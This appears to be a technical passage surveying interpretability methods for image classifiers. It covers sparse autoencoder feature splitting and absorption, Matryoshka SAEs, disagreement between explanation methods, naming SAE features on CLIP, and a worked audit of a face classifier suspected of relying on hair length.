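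SAE features are less orderly. As a dictionary grows, a broad feature often breaks up into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied this mainly in the language model GPT-2, with SAEs of 768 to 98,304 features. When they doubled the smallest dictionary to 1,536 features, 657 of these had no close counterpart in the original. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. Most of the larger SAE's other features were variants of ones the smaller SAE already had.

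A larger dictionary isn't necessarily closer to a final list, either. Suppose a network records three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, two of them active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours these combined features even though colour and shape vary independently.

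To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split an "Einstein" atom into pieces that included scientists, Germany and famous people. Overall, such pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. Nobody has shown that image models behave the same way. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete set of features, and advise trying several sizes for each task.

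Splitting can also leave gaps in what a feature detects. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem, called absorption, in a feature for female words that stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate feature for that name. In an image classifier, a "hair" feature might fail to activate whenever "blonde hair" is active. The explanation for a photograph of a blonde woman would then give no credit to hair in general, and a user could wrongly conclude that only the colour mattered.

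Their remedy is the nested, or Matryoshka, SAE, whose training adds up the reconstruction errors of the first $m$ features for several values of $m$:

$$\sum_{m\in\mathcal M}\Bigl\lVert a-b_{\text{dec}}-\sum_{j\le m}z_j d_j\Bigr\rVert^2$$

Bussmann and colleagues' main version of the nested SAE uses five sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536 features. The smallest reconstruction uses only the first 2,048 features, so a later feature can't represent "Lily" in their place. In a test on the first letters of words, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. The nested SAE explained slightly less variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. They did not test whether people find its features easier to understand.

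Nesting does not produce a hierarchy like that of the segments, because training does not record which narrow features belong under which broad one. When "hair" and "blonde hair" are both active, they split the score, so the share for "hair" does not include the share for "blonde hair". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee that the same features will return in another run. For image features, a larger dictionary did not always match human labels better.

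### Several explanations of one decision

In their 2022 paper, Apicella and colleagues in Naples set the long-term goal of building explanations from features that users select to suit their knowledge and aims. They show three explanations of the same decision, based on flat segments, hierarchical segments and VAE features, and remark that these "seem coherent to each other", but they offer no measure of coherence. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all three explanations start from the same LRP pixel relevances and inherit any mistakes in them.

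*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and found that their explanations often conflicted. Of the practitioners interviewed, 84% had run into such conflicts in their daily work, and they had no principled way to resolve them.

Some explanations seem to conflict only because they use different units. For a face, an explanation based on segments might rank the hair first while one based on VAE features ranks the width of the face first, and the classifier could be using both. An analyst can check by turning each explanation into a prediction about edited pictures. The segment ranking implies that covering the hair will lower the score more than covering the chin, and the VAE ranking implies that widening the face without changing the hair will change the score. If a prediction fails, that explanation is in doubt, although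 the failure may instead be due to an edit that made the picture look unnatural.

Choosing the explanation that feels right cannot replace such a test. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of visual explanations, participants tended to believe a classifier's predictions whether or not they were correct. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that the researchers themselves thought highly of a saliency map for text when it marked the words they would have marked. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) uses an imagined hiring decision to show the harm this could do. A recruiter who believes in PhDs feels surer of a prediction explained by a candidate's PhD than of one explained by an online course, and hires accordingly.

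Users can reasonably choose the kind of feature before they see any results, because that choice only determines which question the explanation will answer. If they choose afterwards, they can pick the evidence that fits what they already believe. Suppose an auditor believes that a face classifier relies on the jaw, and that each of three independent explanations has a one-in-five chance of ranking the jaw first by accident. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.8^3$, or 49%. An auditor who asks for several explanations should therefore report all of them, along with the share of the score that each leaves in the residual.

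### Naming features after finding them

A concept bank has names from the start but covers only what someone thought of. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, take a middle course by training an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and naming its features afterwards. They compare a feature's atom $d_j$ with CLIP's vector $T(v)$ for each of 20,000 common English words and take the closest word:

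$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_{v}\,\cos\bigl(d_j,\,T(v)\bigr)$$

(The printed formula has a minimum, which would pick the least similar word.)

In a user study, people looked at the images that most activated each feature and judged whether they had something in common and whether the name fitted. SAE features did better than CLIP's own neurons on both judgments. The images were less consistent when the atom was far from its word, so a low similarity between the two is a useful sign that a feature's images may be inconsistent. Some features had consistent images but names that didn't fit them.

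The list of words determines how specific the names can be. Two features were both called "bridge" until Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list. When they instead removed "bridge", the names became "Prague" and "Lisbon", cities with a prominent arch bridge and a prominent suspension bridge, respectively. The features had not changed, but a user who read "Prague" in an explanation would be misled.

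People can also correct a classifier if they know what the features represent. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, then removed every feature unrelated to birds. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land.

Strict checks leave most features without a name. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained a different kind of nested SAE, which rebuilds each image from its 64 strongest features, then from a larger number, and so on. They allowed one word per feature, and accepted it only if it was close to the atom and more than twice as similar to it as the next-best word. Only 140 of 6,144 features passed. The second condition is hard to meet when the list contains translations of the same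 word, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", so more than 140 features can probably be named.

### A face classifier suspected of relying on hair

Suppose an auditor suspects that a classifier uses hair length to label faces male or female. The table compares what four kinds of features could contribute to the audit.

| Features | Express hair length | Locate the hair | Reveal a cue nobody named |
|---|---|---|---|
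| Segments | No | Yes | An unexpected region, but not what matters in it |
| VAE features | Yes, if one feature follows length | Roughly, by comparing decoded faces | Yes, if the code retains it |
| SAE features | Possibly, with features for long and short hair | Only if the SAE works on separate parts of the image | Yes, but it may be hard to name |
| Named concept bank | Yes, if someone supplies examples | Only with an additional method | No |

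Image segments convey hair length poorly because long hair, dark hair and curly hair occupy much the same pixels. Short hair is even harder to convey, because the evidence for "male" may be that no hair falls below the ears, in which case the relevant segment is the neck or the background.

Hair length suits a VAE better, since it varies continuously and changes many pixels. The two most relevant features in the Naples group's face experiment seemed to alter hair length and style. *iCaps* (2020), which builds a self-explaining classifier from small groups of neurons called capsules, also learned a feature for hair length. Its other features reflected imbalances in the training photographs, of 3 to 1 for pale skin and 2 to 1 for smiling. An auditor interested only in hair would have missed these imbalances. A VAE could still miss a small cue such as an earring.

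Zaigrajew and colleagues used SAE features to examine a classifier of this kind, trained on CLIP's vectors for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" moved the classifier's prediction for a woman's face towards "male", while strengthening "blonde" moved predictions towards "female". These results cover hair colour but not hair length, and they come from individual faces. This SAE also can't show where in a picture a feature occurs, because it works on a single vector for the whole image.

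Learned features may reveal a cue that is hard to describe. Without using gender labels, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) searched for gender bias in a CelebA classifier that separates blond hair from other hair. The cues were spread over the lips, eyebrows, eyes and sideburns, and no single direction captured them. One concept showed only dark hair. Experiments indicated that it carried a bias, but they didn't identify which aspect of the hair was responsible.

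A ready-made concept bank may lack the concept the auditor wants to test. CelebA has more than 200,000 images, each with 40 labelled attributes, according to *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023). The attributes include baldness, fringes, wavy hair and several hair colours, but not hair length. The auditor could collect pictures of long and short hair and train a concept vector with TCAV. But if most of the long-haired people in those pictures are women, the vector will partly represent sex, and the test will seem to confirm the suspicion even if the classifier ignores hair. Finding where a concept appears in an image takes a further step. *Explaining AI-based Decision Support Systems using Concept Localization Maps* (2020) produced heat maps for concepts such as lipstick and hats in a CelebA gender classifier, but had no outlines of the true regions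 to check them against.

The auditor would do best to start with VAE or SAE features (or the classifier's own neurons, if they are readable), since these might reveal lipstick or pale skin as cues, as well as hair. If the SAE features are named using Rao and colleagues' method, the word list should include "long hair" and "short hair", because otherwise both may be named "hair". The auditor can then test each suspected cue directly. For hair length, that means lengthening and shortening the hair in photographs of both men and women, keeping everything else the same, and counting how often the label changes. Segments are more useful when someone disputes the label on a single photograph and wants to know which part of the photograph influenced it.
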